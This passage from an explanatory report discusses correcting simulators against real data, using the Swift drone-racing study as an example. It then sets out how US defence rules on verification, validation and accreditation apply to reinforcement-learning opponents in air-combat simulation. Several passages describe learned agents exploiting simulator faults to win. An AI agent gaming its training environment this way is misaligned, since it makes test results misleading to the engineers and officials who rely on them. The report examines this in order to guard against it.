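Developers can also measure how the simulator differs from the real system and add the difference to the simulation. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. They first trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. The policy then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its exact position.

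In the recordings, the real drone accelerated differently from the simulated one, and its estimate of its own position drifted. The researchers corrected the simulated acceleration using the average error from the five recorded moments most similar to the drone's current state. For the position estimates, they fitted a statistical model that generates new drifts resembling the recorded ones. These drifts persist over time, so a policy cannot average them out. The researchers then trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

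Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

The researchers also compared Swift with a policy trained by randomisation. Both completed the track in an idealised simulator. When the team added realistic aerodynamics, realistic sensor errors or both, the randomised policy failed to finish a single lap, while Swift slowed only slightly. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is "not entirely fair", because Swift had trained on real data and the other policy had not. The simulated sensor errors also came from the same statistical model that Swift had trained with. When the researchers gave the competing methods that model too, those methods completed more of the track, but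 only Swift finished reliably. Randomisation can therefore miss the errors that matter, though other randomisation ranges might have worked better. The races are stronger evidence for the corrections, because the team could not adjust real-world conditions to suit Swift.

The corrections are based on 800 to 1,000 samples from one track. If a policy flew somewhere different, the method would still use the five closest samples, even if they barely resembled the new situation. A learned opponent could learn to fly in those places if the borrowed corrections happened to help it, so developers need to record new flights after retraining and check whether the policy has moved away from the data. For Swift, a second round of flights and retraining changed almost nothing.

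Correction has been harder in more recent work. The humanoid robot that learned to lift a box needed repeated rounds of correction. Singh made walking-robot simulators more accurate over short stretches, but most of them still produced policies that could not walk. A correction that reduces the average error can create a new error that a policy learns to rely on.

Air forces can record their own aircraft as often as their budgets allow, but they can rarely record an enemy's. For foreign weapons, they usually have only wide ranges of possible values and a list of effects they may have missed.

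### What the US rules require

Armed forces approve simulators through verification, validation and accreditation. US Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 sets out the general process and defines the three terms (DoD, 2024). Verification checks that the simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that use.

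For example, the AlphaDogfight simulator would pass verification if it applied its gun damage formula correctly. Validation would compare the formula with real gunfire and show that it greatly overstates the damage from head-on shots. An official might then accredit the simulator for studying how agents turn and climb, but not for estimating how often they would shoot each other down.

The instruction applies to every model that supports the department's decisions. It requires a record of the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data sources, the known limitations and the person who made the decision. It recommends the templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard, for this record. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. A learned opponent could be difficult to judge, because the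 agency may have data on an enemy's missile but none on tactics that only a machine has tried.

Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace live data in operational tests, which judge whether a system works under realistic conditions, or in live-fire tests of survivability and lethality. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), also called Manual 5000.102, requires validation plans to follow the outline in MIL-STD-3022 and to list the conditions testers will vary, those they will not, and any missing parameters that could significantly affect the results. Testers may not validate a model with the data they used to create, fit or train it. A team that corrected its simulator as Swift's developers did would therefore need further flights to validate it.

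The manual also distinguishes random errors, which shrink as testers collect more samples, from constant errors, which do not. Reports must include estimates of both. When there are no live data, testers can use sensitivity analysis, a more detailed model or expert review, but the lack of data may sometimes rule out accreditation.

A companion, Manual 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) explicitly excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. The simulator still needs accreditation under the other two documents. DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers earlier, developmental testing of autonomous systems, promotes adversarial testing and assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is fit for its purpose.

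These rules were still current in the second half of 2026. The department now calls itself the Department of War. Its list *DoW Issuances*, with entries up to 28 August 2026, gives the 2024 version of the instruction. Its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with entries up to 10 July 2026, shows no changes to either manual, so the exclusion of reinforcement learning remained in place.

### Whether an earlier approval carries over

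Under these rules, approving a simulator for human trainees does not automatically approve it for a learned opponent. The instruction defines intended use to include the problem the user wants to solve and how the user will apply the model, for example with a person taking part. Training a policy over billions of steps is a different application from giving a pilot an hour's practice. For operational tests, Manual 5000.102 also requires reviewers to check whether earlier validation suits the new use.

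Much depends on how officials word the intended use. If the earlier approval covers "air-combat training", a hurried reviewer could decide that it includes training a learning agent as well as training pilots. Neither the instruction nor Manual 5000.102 sets separate requirements for simulators in which an agent learns by trial and error.

An approval based on scripted opponents also carries over poorly to learned ones. Scripted opponents create the situations their author planned, and engineers can check those. Manual 5000.102 recommends the better approach of spreading test points across the whole range of conditions, but evenly spread tests can easily miss a fault that occurs in few conditions, even if a learned opponent reaches it in every fight.

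Developers could keep the opponent within the conditions that engineers have validated, for instance by ending any training fight that goes outside them. This would make the old approval more relevant, but the opponent could no longer discover tactics outside those conditions, and it could still exploit small errors within them.

Developers can also train an opponent in one simulator and test it in the approved one. Simulators built for pilots are often too slow for reinforcement learning, so developers tend to train in simpler, faster ones. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* describes moving agents from these into military simulators as an unsolved challenge and calls for common standards. An opponent trained elsewhere has had no chance to learn the approved simulator's particular faults. Developers lose this advantage if they train 50 opponents and keep the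 one that scores best in the approved simulator, because that selection also favours opponents that happen to exploit its faults.

### What an approver could ask for

The official approving a simulator could first ask for a statement of intended use that names the opponent, its reward and what it represents. A fairly inaccurate simulator can be good enough if the opponent is used to suggest possible weaknesses for engineers to check, because a false lead wastes only the time spent investigating it. The simulator needs to be much more accurate if the opponent's win rate will help decide whether an air force buys a missile. The official could reasonably accredit the same simulator for the first use but not the second.

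The manual's list of missing parameters would be more useful if developers stated which tactics each omission favours. For example, if they wrote "no missile energy loss, which favours firing early and leaving" instead of "simplified missile model", a reviewer would know what to look for in the opponent's fights.

The approver could then ask for a search for exploits. The developers would train several agents with different rewards in the simulator and report every exploit found, its fix and what happened when the agents trained again. Manual 5000.102 requires accreditation only before the runs that count as official results, so developers can do this work first and present one corrected version instead of seeking approval after every patch.

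Testers could plot the conditions at the moments that decided the final opponent's fights alongside the conditions covered by real data. If most of its kills happen where engineers have no measurements, little evidence supports its win rate, even if the simulator is accurate on average. Testers could also vary each uncertain parameter across its range and report the lowest win rate as well as the average.

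Manual 5000.101 requires independent test data that developers never see. Although the manual excludes reinforcement learning, an approver could apply the same idea by withholding a second simulator from the developers, built by another team with different missile and sensor models. Testers would run the finished opponent in it once. If the developers used the result to improve the opponent, the approver would need a new simulator for the next test.

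Finally, the approval should lapse after any important change. Instruction 5000.61 already ties accreditation to a version of the simulator. For a learned opponent, a new reward or a longer training run matters as much as a new version, because with either one the opponent can find a fault that was already in the simulator.
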